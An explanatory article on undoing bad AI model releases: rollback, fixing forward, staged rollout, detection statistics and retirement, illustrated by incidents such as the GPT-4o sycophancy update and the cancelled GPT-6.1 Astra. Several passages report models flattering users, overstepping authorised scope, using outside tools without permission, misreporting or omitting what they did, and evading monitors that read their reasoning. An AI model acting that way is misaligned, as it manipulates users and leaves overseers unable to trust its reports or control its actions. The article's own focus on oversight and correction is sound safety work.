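# Rolling Back and Retiring AI Model Versions After a Bad Release

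## Model versions and the ways of undoing a release

Companies release large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as named or numbered versions. A new version may give dangerous answers or perform worse than the one before it, and the developer may not find out until millions of people have started using it. The developer can then roll the release back, which means returning the earlier version to service, or retire it, which means permanently ending access to it. Both options give some reason for hope about AI mistakes, because each release is a fixed object that its developer can withdraw.

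### What a version is

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns input text into output. Training sets the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) divides a model's life into four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the weights are frozen before deployment, a model in service learns nothing from the people who talk to it. Any feedback the developer collects from them goes into training another model, which is released separately later. A *version* is one such fixed set of weights, released under a name or a date.

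Customers who build their own software on a model reach it through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and they pick the model by an identifier. The identifier may refer to a *dated snapshot*, a version whose weights the provider promises not to change, or it may be an *alias*, a name that the provider can point at a different version at any time. Customers can't reliably tell from the form of an identifier whether the weights behind it can change. According to *Model IDs and versioning*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which also has no date in it, is a fixed version. In OpenAI's *Changelog*, `gpt-5.6` is an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`.

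A hosted chatbot includes more than the model's weights. The provider puts a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions, ahead of whatever the user types. *Safety classifiers*, which are smaller models, screen requests or answers and block some of them. A router decides where each request goes. The chatbot may also have tools, such as web search, and a stored memory, usually a written summary of earlier conversations that the software inserts at the start of the next one. Together with the weights, these parts make up the *served configuration*. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) lists six parts in the configuration of an agent (a model that carries out tasks in many steps, using tools): the model, its prompts, its persistent memory, its tools, the logic that coordinates them, and the governance constraints, such as permissions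 and required approvals. A change to any of the five parts other than the model can also change what the agent does.

### The same weights under another configuration

Undoing part of a release can take as little as deleting a line from a system prompt. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, on 16 April 2026, it added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool. The line told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Users were by then complaining about Claude Code for other reasons as well, and in the investigation that followed, engineers ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one of these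 tests showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the line on 20 April. API customers were unaffected because they used the same weights without Claude Code's prompt.

The 3% drop appeared in both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. A developer who blamed the new weights and switched Claude Code back to Opus 4.6, but kept the same prompt, would not have fixed it. Developers need to know which part of the configuration caused a fault before they can choose what to restore.

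Faults elsewhere in the system can do more damage than a prompt. InfoQ (2025) reported on three overlapping infrastructure faults at Anthropic in the late summer of 2025. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August, and a compiler fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic attributed the trouble to infrastructure alone. It now tells customers that when the model behind a stable identifier starts to behave differently, the most likely cause is a change in the serving infrastructure, and it describes such differences as minor. They may usually be minor, but a promise not to change the weights does not cover everything that affects what the user receives.

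### Seven terms for correcting, ending and outlasting a release

A *bad release* is a version or configuration whose harm is discovered after it reaches users, and its *predecessor* is the version or configuration it replaced. *Rollback* returns the predecessor to service. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025 after an update made the model flatter its users. Anthropic's removal of the length limits was also a rollback, but of a prompt rather than weights. A rollback may need to restore more than weights or a prompt. Lonkar's inventory includes tool and API versions, feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off), the router's state and, if the release altered the stored memory, an earlier copy of that memory.

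*Fixing forward* leaves the new version in service and corrects it there, with a new prompt, a filter or further training. For example, on 26 March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug made the software clear it again on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Engineers fixed the bug in a new release of the tool on 10 April. A forward fix may keep whatever was good in the new release, but it gives users a configuration that nobody has used yet, whereas a rollback returns them to behaviour they already know.

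*Pinning* is a customer's decision to keep calling a specific model version. A firm whose software calls `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` keeps receiving the same weights when newer versions appear, so a bad update published under another name does not affect it. *Deprecation* is the provider's notice that a version will shut down on a stated date, and *retirement* is the end of access on that date, whether or not the provider keeps the weights. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists both dates for a group of older image models. The company gave notice on 2 June 2026, recommended `gpt-image-2` as the replacement, and set the removal for 1 December. The models were deprecated but still usable during those six months.

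*Suspension* also ends access, but only temporarily. In July 2025, a code update fed outdated instructions to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then began producing abusive posts in which it called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before the company temporarily disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The team then made a forward fix by removing the outdated code.

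*Recall* is an attempt to remove a version from people who already hold or use it. Asking hospitals to delete a diagnostic model from their own servers would be a recall, but merely ceasing to offer the model to new hospitals would not. Article 3 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act similarly defines recall as any measure that aims to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. The act uses *withdrawal* for measures that aim to stop a system in the supply chain from coming onto the market. Both definitions depend on a measure's aim, so an attempt that retrieves only half the copies still counts as a recall.

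### From batch training to reversibility

The hopeful argument begins with the fact that developers train models in batches, for strong reasons. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new tends to get worse at what it knew before. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives this as the reason that today's language models are largely static. Another is cost, because hardware runs a set of weights cheaply only when it processes many requests together. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that running a model such as DeepSeek V3 efficiently takes more than 2,400 simultaneous streams of text, and that one person with a private set of weights might face a hundredfold cost penalty or worse. These are rough estimates, but they explain why one version serves everybody.

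If a model changes only in batches, each release stays fixed, and so what people learn about it stays true. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists what a released model accumulates before its retirement: a benchmark report, integration tests, a red-team review (an organised attempt to make the model misbehave) and increasingly an outside sign-off, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. Training a successor produces a new file and leaves the old one unchanged. When a bad release comes to light, its predecessor therefore still exists, with its test record intact and a period of public use behind it. The developer can restore it and give users the behaviour they had before. On this view, the harm from a bad update is limited to some days or weeks of bad service and the trouble of switching.

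This reasoning is usually assumed rather than argued for. Most people who spell out its premises think they will soon fail or never held. *Position* (2026), a paper on systems trained by reward, sets out the safety case for fixed systems (developers can test them exhaustively and catalogue their failures before release) and then rejects it. It argues that the world changes around a fixed system, so the system either degrades or needs people to step in, and that both carry risks. This is a good objection to leaving a version in service for years, but a weaker one to going back to last month's version for a fortnight, which is what most rollbacks would involve.

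Continual learning is a more serious threat to the argument. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* counts an agent as a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of an imaginary programming assistant, CodeBot, whose weights shift a little each time a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. When CodeBot refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. Over thousands of conversations, CodeBot picks up the pattern and refuses less often. Nobody attacked it, and no single update caused the change, so there is no bad release to roll back. The initiative compares this with a model that looks up harmful material in a document, which the operator can delete. Removing a harmful pattern from the weights requires altering them selectively, and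 the initiative says nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

Patel expects daily weight updates to eliminate the point between training and deployment when most proposed safety checks would take place, and suggests inspecting developers monthly or quarterly instead. In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Samuel Knoche similarly argues that many current methods for alignment, the work of getting a model to behave as its developers intend, assume frozen weights, and that safety properties present at release could drift through ordinary use. Both write mainly about testing, but their concerns also apply to rollback, which needs an earlier state that has been tested.

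A developer can still save copies of a system that learns continually. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose circuit-breakers that would pause learning or roll it back. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a possible arrangement in which companies keep the learning system in-house and periodically release tested snapshots of it, each a drop-in replacement for the last. Saved copies help less when the decline was gradual, because someone must then decide which copy came before it, and going back discards everything useful the system has learned since. There may also be many systems to restore. The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that if models develop with individual use, there will be at least as many models as users. Developers could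 still reverse a release in that case, but it would take longer and lose more.

Present systems are also not quite as fixed as assumed in this argument. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish learning within a single conversation, learning through a store that persists between conversations, and learning in the weights. In May 2026 they described the first two as already widely used and weight changes after deployment as a research topic. A chatbot with memory therefore has fixed weights, but the configuration served to users changes with every conversation. Wilf-Townsend notes that the programming company Cursor updates its Tab model several times a day. If those updates are separate releases, each still has a predecessor, but that predecessor has been in use for only a few hours.

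### Five conditions for undoing a release

Batch training means that an earlier version existed and that training its successor did not alter it, but undoing a bad release takes more than this. Five conditions must all hold, and if any one fails, some of the harm remains.

1. The fault is noticed while reversal still helps. Somebody has to recognise the harm, trace it to the release, and do both before most of the damage has happened.
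2. An acceptable predecessor can still be served. The developer must have kept the old weights, along with the hardware and software to run them and the rest of the old configuration, and the old version must not have a fault as bad as the new one's.
3. The developer controls every running copy. A switch on the developer's own servers changes nothing for a model that people have downloaded and run themselves.
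4. The harm stops when the version stops. This concerns whatever the version has already written, stored or done. Lonkar notes that restoring a configuration does not reverse an agent's irreversible actions in the outside world.
5. Those who depend on the version can be moved off it. They include companies whose software expects its particular behaviour and people who have grown used to it, and a replacement has to serve them well enough that they can leave.

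## Preparing a release that can be undone, and noticing that it is bad

Noticing the fault in time and having an acceptable predecessor ready to run are two of the five conditions, and both depend largely on work the developer does before release. After a bad release, nobody can recover deleted weights, or identify which version produced an answer if the logs didn't record the version.

### What to have ready

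The developer needs to keep the predecessor in a form that can run, with the whole served configuration saved under one label, including the classifiers' thresholds and the serving software, so that an engineer can restore it all together. Many teams already keep a model registry, which *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes as giving each trained model an identity, a version and a promotion stage. A registry that covered only weights would not have helped Anthropic in April 2026, when the fault in Claude Code was in a prompt.

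The classifiers belong in the set because they can hide a fault in the weights. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes outside tests of one OpenAI model under several safeguard configurations. With the full production safeguards, every variant refused all the test requests for help evading biological screening. With the system-level classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request before the public release on 17 November. If OpenAI had launched the early variant and later had to switch off a faulty classifier, users would have had access to a model that rarely refused such requests.

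To return to an old model, a developer needs hardware to run it as well as the stored weights. A large model occupies many specialised chips, and a company that launches a new version will want to give it the old one's machines. Some software teams run the old and new systems side by side, called *blue-green deployment*, so that they can go back by just redirecting traffic. For a large language model, this could nearly double the hardware bill. A cheaper plan is to keep the old model serving a small share of traffic, and to agree in advance which training runs and experiments to take machines from if it has to serve all users again. The old model must also be able to read its data after a rollback, so the developer should copy any stored memory before changing its format.

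An old version can become outdated. Qin and colleagues point out that reverting ordinary software restores a state known to be good, but a trained module's old parameters may no longer suit their surroundings. The tools a chatbot calls may have changed, and people may have found new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). The developer should therefore run current tests on the old version too, including tests written since its release.

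Rolling back a release can bring back a fault that the new model had fixed. OpenAI built a test after its agents acted against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, did so in 0% of cases, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without production safeguards, did so in 48%. If OpenAI had rolled Astra back to Sol because of a different fault, this one would have returned, and OpenAI would have had to rely on the production safeguards to contain it.

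Logs should record the full configuration that produced each answer. Anthropic's 2025 routing error affected only some requests to a model, and an analyst could not identify those requests from a log that names only the model. Recording the configuration also lets an analyst compare complaints about the new and old versions over the same hours.

The developer should write down before launch what will trigger a rollback and who can order one. A usable trigger specifies a measure, a threshold, a period and a person. For instance, if the confirmed rate of dangerous medical answers stays 50% above the predecessor's for 24 hours, the engineer on duty returns all traffic to the predecessor without asking the product team. People who settle this after launch are under pressure, with customers already praising the new features, and can easily decide to wait for one more day of data. For the gravest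 harms, a single confirmed case should be enough to trigger a rollback.

Finally, the team should rehearse a rollback. On an ordinary day, engineers can send a small share of live traffic back to the predecessor, time the switch and check that the old configuration still works with current data. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a second simulated robot study from the same research group, requires a "recovery compatibility" check before every upgrade goes live, to establish whether rollback, fallback and safe shutdown would still work with the new module in place.

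### Staged rollout and exposure

In a *staged rollout*, which software engineers also call a canary release, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users and widens the share in steps, while the predecessor serves everyone else. A simple formula gives the number of people a fault reaches, and for how long:

exposure = users × share reached × time to notice

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million daily users and its developer takes five days to notice a fault in a new version. Releasing that version to everyone at once would produce 500 million user-days of exposure. If the developer releases it to 1% of users for two days, 10% for the next two and 50% on the fifth, the total is 2 + 20 + 50 = 72 million, about a seventh as much. Most of that comes from the last day, so holding at 10% for another day would reduce exposure more than starting at 0.1%.

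However, if the developer detects faults by counting cases, a smaller share takes longer to produce the same count, so the total exposure is about the same. Staging reduces exposure most during delays that more traffic would not shorten. Users may need days to realise that something is wrong, engineers need time to trace the fault, and managers need time to agree on a response. During those delays, a version at 1% reaches a hundredth of the people it would reach at full release. Staging also makes rolling back easier, because at 10% the previous version is still running for the other 90%, with nearly enough hardware for everyone.

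Some prominent staged releases of AI models have had other purposes. At the US government's request, OpenAI first previewed GPT-5.6 with a small group of trusted partners, and it continued testing during the preview. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT customers and API developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI started with businesses so they could address vulnerabilities first.

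Such stages restrict who can misuse a powerful model and give defenders a head start, but they are a weaker way of noticing faults. Selected organisations do not use a chatbot the way the public does, so they might never see a fault in how it talks to a distressed teenager. To compare two versions fairly, the developer has to assign ordinary users to each one at random.

### How many conversations it takes

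The size of the test groups depends on how rare the fault is. Suppose a certain bad behaviour occurs in 1% of the predecessor's conversations and the new version raises this to 1.5%. The developer chooses a significance level, here 5%, which is the chance of a false alarm when the versions do not differ, and a power, here 80%, which is the chance of detecting the rise when it is real. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, each group needs about

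*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

conversations. The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values from the normal distribution that correspond to those two choices. For a rise from 1% to 1.5%, *n* is about 7,700. The difference between the rates enters as a square, so rare faults need far larger groups. The last column below assumes that the new version handles a million conversations a day, which is 1% of a service with 100 million.

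| Rise in the bad behaviour | Conversations per group | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 | 11 minutes |
| 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 6 hours |
| 1 to 2 in 100,000 | 2.35 million | 2.4 days |
| 1 to 2 in a million | 23.5 million | 3 to 4 weeks |

When the rates being compared are 1 and 2 in 100,000, the comparison rests on about 24 bad conversations in one group and 47 in the other. That many is acceptable for detecting rude answers but not for detecting encouragement to suicide, so the gravest harms need a trigger that can fire before there is enough data for a statistical comparison.

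These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that someone can identify bad conversations without error. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, false flags far outnumber real cases, and detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 100,000 takes about 160 million conversations per group. An analyst learns less from several conversations with the same user than from the same number with different users. A developer who watches twenty independent measures at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm per comparison when nothing is wrong.

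The same arithmetic limits what a developer can learn before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of the model's misbehavior, based on simulated deployment on internal traffic from the company's programming tool. Such a simulation is probably closer to real work than invented test questions are, and a large one will show common faults. But a simulation of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of containing no case of a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, so the developer has to keep monitoring after release.

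### Faults the measure cannot register

All of this assumes that the developer is measuring the right thing. If the measurements don't detect a fault, every stage looks healthy and the release widens on schedule. Adding more users does not help if nobody checks their conversations for that fault. OpenAI, for example, had no specific test for flattery before the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

Qin and colleagues ran into the problem by accident in *Evolving Skill Modules*. They built a software shield to block a simulated robot's unsafe actions and scored it by how many violations it removed. It removed 98% to 100% of them on five of the six tasks, but it did so by stopping the robot. The researchers had set a forbidden zone across the middle of the robot's workspace, and the shield replaced any action there with no movement. With the shield on, the robot never succeeded at any of the six tasks,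 but the program that ran the experiment did not record task success. Each measure of harm needs a measure of usefulness next to it, because a chatbot that refused every request would do equally well on a test that counted only harmful answers.

A developer often learns what to measure only from an incident. OpenAI created its scope test, on which GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly, after the Hugging Face incident, so a staged rollout of Sol could not have used it. A developer that has kept old weights and labelled logs can run a new test on earlier versions and find out when a fault began.

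Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews OpenAI's safety findings for its November release, in which GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. He concludes that such monitoring has, or will soon have, little value where it matters most, though he grants that monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage. That seems a fair reading. It means that a good result before release should count for somewhat less with these models than with earlier ones, and that a developer should monitor the model's actions as well as its written reasoning.

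### Checking before release against reverting after it

A developer can work on keeping bad versions out or on removing them quickly. *Evolving Skill Modules* compares the two. Qin and colleagues trained a simulated two-armed robot to fit a peg into a hole, retraining its skills over 13 rounds. In rounds 5, 8 and 11, they replaced the newly trained skills with a faulty version, made by adding random noise to the parameters. They did this in each of four runs, so they tested each way of handling updates on 12 faulty ones.

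Under the first policy, before releasing a candidate, the researchers ran it and the version in service on 30 fresh episodes each. They rejected the candidate if its average score was more than 10% lower. Under the rollback policy, they released every candidate and restored the previous version whenever performance in service fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. For comparison, they also released every candidate without any rollback.

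The check stopped all 12 faulty updates. Qin and colleagues had almost guaranteed this by injecting faults large enough to lower the score by 16% to 36%. The more informative result is that the check also rejected 22.5% of the candidates with no injected fault, although some of those may have been worse than the version in service.

The rule never triggered a rollback without cause. It caught all three faults in three of the four runs but none in the fourth, where every drop stayed within the 15% that the rule tolerated. An average of 2.25 catches out of 3 would hide the fact that a user of the fourth robot had no protection. When the researchers tried weaker faults, none that caused a drop of less than 15% triggered a rollback. The threshold in a written rollback trigger likewise sets how much harm the developer will tolerate.

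Rollback did not speed up recovery either. Performance returned after about one round with or without it, since another round of training usually repaired the damage. The study concludes that the check should come before the rollback, because a check examines a version before it goes into service, while a rollback can only react afterwards.

*Governed Capability Evolution* tests a longer sequence of safeguards, again in simulation, over six rounds of upgrades and 15 random seeds. A new module passes compatibility checks and trials in a sandbox (an isolated test environment). It then runs in *shadow*, receiving live inputs while the old module keeps control, before taking over with monitoring and rollback available. Shadow running exposed 40% of the regressions that sandbox tests alone missed. With the full sequence, no unsafe module went live in any round. When new modules simply replaced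 old ones, the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. The safeguards lowered task success from 72.9% to 67.4%. Although the system was designed to make rollback work, rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of the cases where a module's behaviour drifted after it had taken over.

None of these percentages applies to a large language model. The robots had a few skills and a single score, and a chatbot's developer has far more traffic to learn from. Random noise makes a robot worse at its whole task, but a bad chatbot release may be better than its predecessor in most respects and worse in one that nobody is scoring. Such faults are probably harder to catch, both before release and after. Rollback is also more valuable than it was in the peg experiment, because the robots got new skills every round and a developer may need weeks to train a replacement model. The argument about order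 still applies, since it depends only on who has been exposed when the fault is discovered. So does the warning about averages, because a detector that works on most releases can still miss one entirely.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled before launch

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model had been due in October in ChatGPT and Codex, the company's programming tool. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported that it did worse than its predecessor on two internal evaluations, one of staying within authorised scope and the other of reporting its actions.

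The faults were serious but ordinary for an agent. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was not always honest about what it had or had not done. It would push ahead with a task without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. It had also improved by becoming less "lazy", or less inclined to give up on a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and having it persist through difficulty. An overall score could easily have hidden the problem, because the gain in persistence might have outweighed the losses in honesty and staying within scope.

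Stopping at this point was less disruptive than a rollback would have been, because GPT-6.1 Astra had not reached the public. Its predecessor was still in service on its own hardware, no customer had built software around the new model, and no user had given it access to an inbox. The two faults would also have made a later reversal unusually hard. Restoring the old weights does not undo what an agent did when it overstepped its permissions, and if the agent misreports those actions, the people cleaning up cannot rely on its account of them.

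By cancelling the release, OpenAI gave up the improvement in persistence and was delayed by some weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI had accepted a similar delay in August, when it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It released the model four weeks later. The pause on internal work is relevant here because cancelling a release does not by itself stop a model from doing harm inside the company.

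Outsiders could say little about how close the decision was. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He said OpenAI was right to withhold it, but that the published information did not show how likely it was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the test it failed may not remove the underlying cause.

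The release of GPT-6.2 Astra gives some support to that warning. Mowshowitz reports that, according to OpenAI, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for two faults, one of them similar to this, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

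## Choosing a correction and carrying out a rollback

No user lost anything they already had when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. But after a public release, the developer has to correct a version while people are using it, and every available correction takes something away from someone.

### The menu of corrections

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do about a dangerous model that is already in service. The developer can limit who uses the model, how often they use it, what they may use it for or what it can do, or can shut it down. Much of the paper's approach, developed at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, comes from the way security teams respond to break-ins. The paper focuses on catastrophic risks, but most of the list suits smaller faults too.

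Rollback has no row of its own in their table. It comes up only under removal from the market, where they note that a developer may have to pull earlier versions as well if it is unclear whether going back would solve the problem. Rewriting the system prompt is missing too, although OpenAI tried that first in April 2025. With both added, the main choices look like this:

| Correction | For | Against |
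|---|---|---|
| Prompt change | Engineers can make it within hours and undo it as easily | The weights keep the tendency, and API customers who write their own prompts get no benefit |
| Classifier or output filter | It blocks recognisable content, such as malware or viral genome sequences, and leaves the rest of the service alone | It misses faults of tone or judgement and blocks some harmless answers |
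| Narrower access | It can target the users, tools or uses where the harm occurs | The developer has to know who the users are and what they are doing |
| Rollback | It returns everyone to behaviour they know | It brings back the predecessor's faults and needs the old configuration and the hardware to run it |
| Full shutdown | It stops new harm from the hosted model at once | It breaks every product that depends on the model |

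A developer can narrow access to a model by blocking one abusive customer, capping the number of prompts per hour, stopping the model from browsing the web, or shortening its context window, which is the amount of text it can take into account at once. The developer can also keep an *allowlist* of approved customers who stay connected when everyone else loses access.

O'Brien and his co-authors use two invented cases to show how the choice of correction depends on the threat. In one, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send each hour, which makes it practical to run the model as an agent for long stretches. Political operatives then use such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers on its allowlist, such as emergency services. This rolls back a single setting, and it works because the company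 knows which setting made the long-running agents practical.

In the other case, a company's filters work for six months, until attackers use a leaked rival model to write prompts that get past them faster than the company can patch them. The company considers keeping access open for approved customers, but decides that the attackers could break into their accounts, and removes the model entirely. A rollback would probably have failed here, since the older version would have used the same filters.

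Shutting down a model becomes a harder decision as more people build on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few products depended on either model by then. They expect companies to be more reluctant to pull models that customers have built into their own services, where an abrupt shutdown might even lead to deaths. They recommend preparing in advance, with contracts that allow the developer to restrict a model and fallback systems for the customers whom an interruption would harm most. They also suggest letting software trigger some restrictions automatically when a failure develops too quickly for people to meet and decide on a response.

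### How often companies restrict or withdraw a system

Nobody knows how often developers use each of these corrections, because companies announce only some of them. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) counted the responses reported in the press. They took 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, each entry represented by one news article, and used a language model to list the responses each article described. The model found no response in 2,803 entries, and a formatting error lost nine more, leaving 6,893 to classify.

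The restriction and withdrawal category covers disabling a feature, pausing a rollout and taking a model offline. Depending on the database, it appeared in 19.5% to 25.2% of the classified entries. That puts the total between 1,340 and 1,740 entries, or 14% to 18% of all 9,705. Investigations (about a third of the classified entries) and action by courts and regulators were both more common.

The category for restrictions on a system or feature does not separate a rollback from a ban on one feature, or a suspension from a permanent withdrawal. The labels are also rough. In a blind check of 300 entries, one annotator found a restriction in 39 and the other in 56. The technology site CNET paused its AI-written articles after people found errors in them, but neither of the two entries on that case has a restriction label. An entry about ChatGPT falsely calling a man a murderer does have one,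 but only because the article mentioned that Apple had suspended an unrelated news tool.

Developers probably restrict or revert their systems more often than these databases suggest, because the press covers lawsuits but usually not changed prompts. But the count also includes announced measures that nobody confirmed. Popchanovska and colleagues did not try to measure whether any response worked, so a developer can't use their figures to choose a correction.

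### A worked decision

A developer can compare the options by estimating the harm under each. Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day. The new version causes a certain harm in 0.5% of them, and its predecessor caused it in 0.1%. The developer can leave the new version in service for the ten days it takes to train a corrected one, or it can roll back, which takes one day, and train the corrected version in the meantime.

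| Choice | Bad conversations on day 1 | Bad conversations on days 2 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix forward | 0.5 million | 4.5 million | 5 million |
| Roll back | 0.5 million | 0.9 million | 1.4 million |
| Roll back, and another harm returns | 0.5 million | 5.4 million | 5.9 million |

Rollback is clearly the better choice in the first two rows. In the third, the update that introduced the new harm also reduced a different one, which the developer considers equally bad, by 0.5 percentage points. Rolling back would return that harm to its earlier rate for nine days. At half a million conversations a day, that adds 22,500 cases, which makes rollback the worse choice.

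The general rule is simpler than the table. If *N* is the number of conversations a day, the bad conversations that a rollback avoids are

*N* × (new version's harm rate − predecessor's harm rate) × (days to fix − days to roll back)

where each rate includes every kind of harm that differs between the versions. In the first case this is 100 million × 0.4% × 9, or 3.6 million. In the second, the predecessor's rate is 0.6% and the answer is minus 0.9 million. As long as a rollback is quicker than a repair, the time either takes affects only how much is at stake. Which option is better depends entirely on which version does less harm overall. In this example, the two come out even if the update had cut the other harm by 0.4 points.

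Developers will rarely find two harms equally bad. If one case of the returning harm counts for half as much as one case of the new harm, the figure in the third row falls to 3.65 million and rollback is again the better option. People at the company may disagree sharply about this weight, especially if the harms are as different as flattery and bad medical advice.

If a quick patch, such as a new system prompt, halves the new version's harm from the second day, fixing forward produces 2.75 million bad conversations, still about twice as many as the simple rollback. The patch would have to remove more than 80% of the harm to do better than rolling back to a predecessor with a rate of 0.1%. But if the predecessor would bring back the second harm, even a patch that only halves the new version's harm is much better than rolling back.

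The developer could also suspend the service for the day the rollback takes. That would prevent half a million bad conversations, but also 99.5 million harmless ones, or 199 for each bad one. Suspension would be hard to justify if the model were flattering users, but it might be the obvious choice if the model were giving instructions that could kill someone.

Finding the rates is the hard part in practice. A developer that has just discovered a fault may never have measured it in the previous version, and the people working on the incident can easily forget what the update improved. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows how little a company may know when it has to decide.

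### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Between launching GPT-4o in May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process behind these updates. The company takes a pre-trained model and trains it on ideal answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

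The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT. Such ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (trying to please the user). The updated model complimented people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

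Before release, OpenAI found nothing alarming in its standard evaluations of the model's behaviour, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model by hand were worried about its changed tone and style, and some said that it "felt" slightly off, but nobody named sycophancy as the fault. OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' unease against the good test results. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

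The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. In such tests OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and it had just trained the model to earn good ratings. A version that flattered people into approving of it would do well on that measure. The expert testers' impressions were vague, but they were at least separate from the reward used in training.

OpenAI began rolling out the new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday 25 April. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late on Sunday they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began returning all traffic to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*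 put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and the bad release was fully available to them for about three days before the rollback started.

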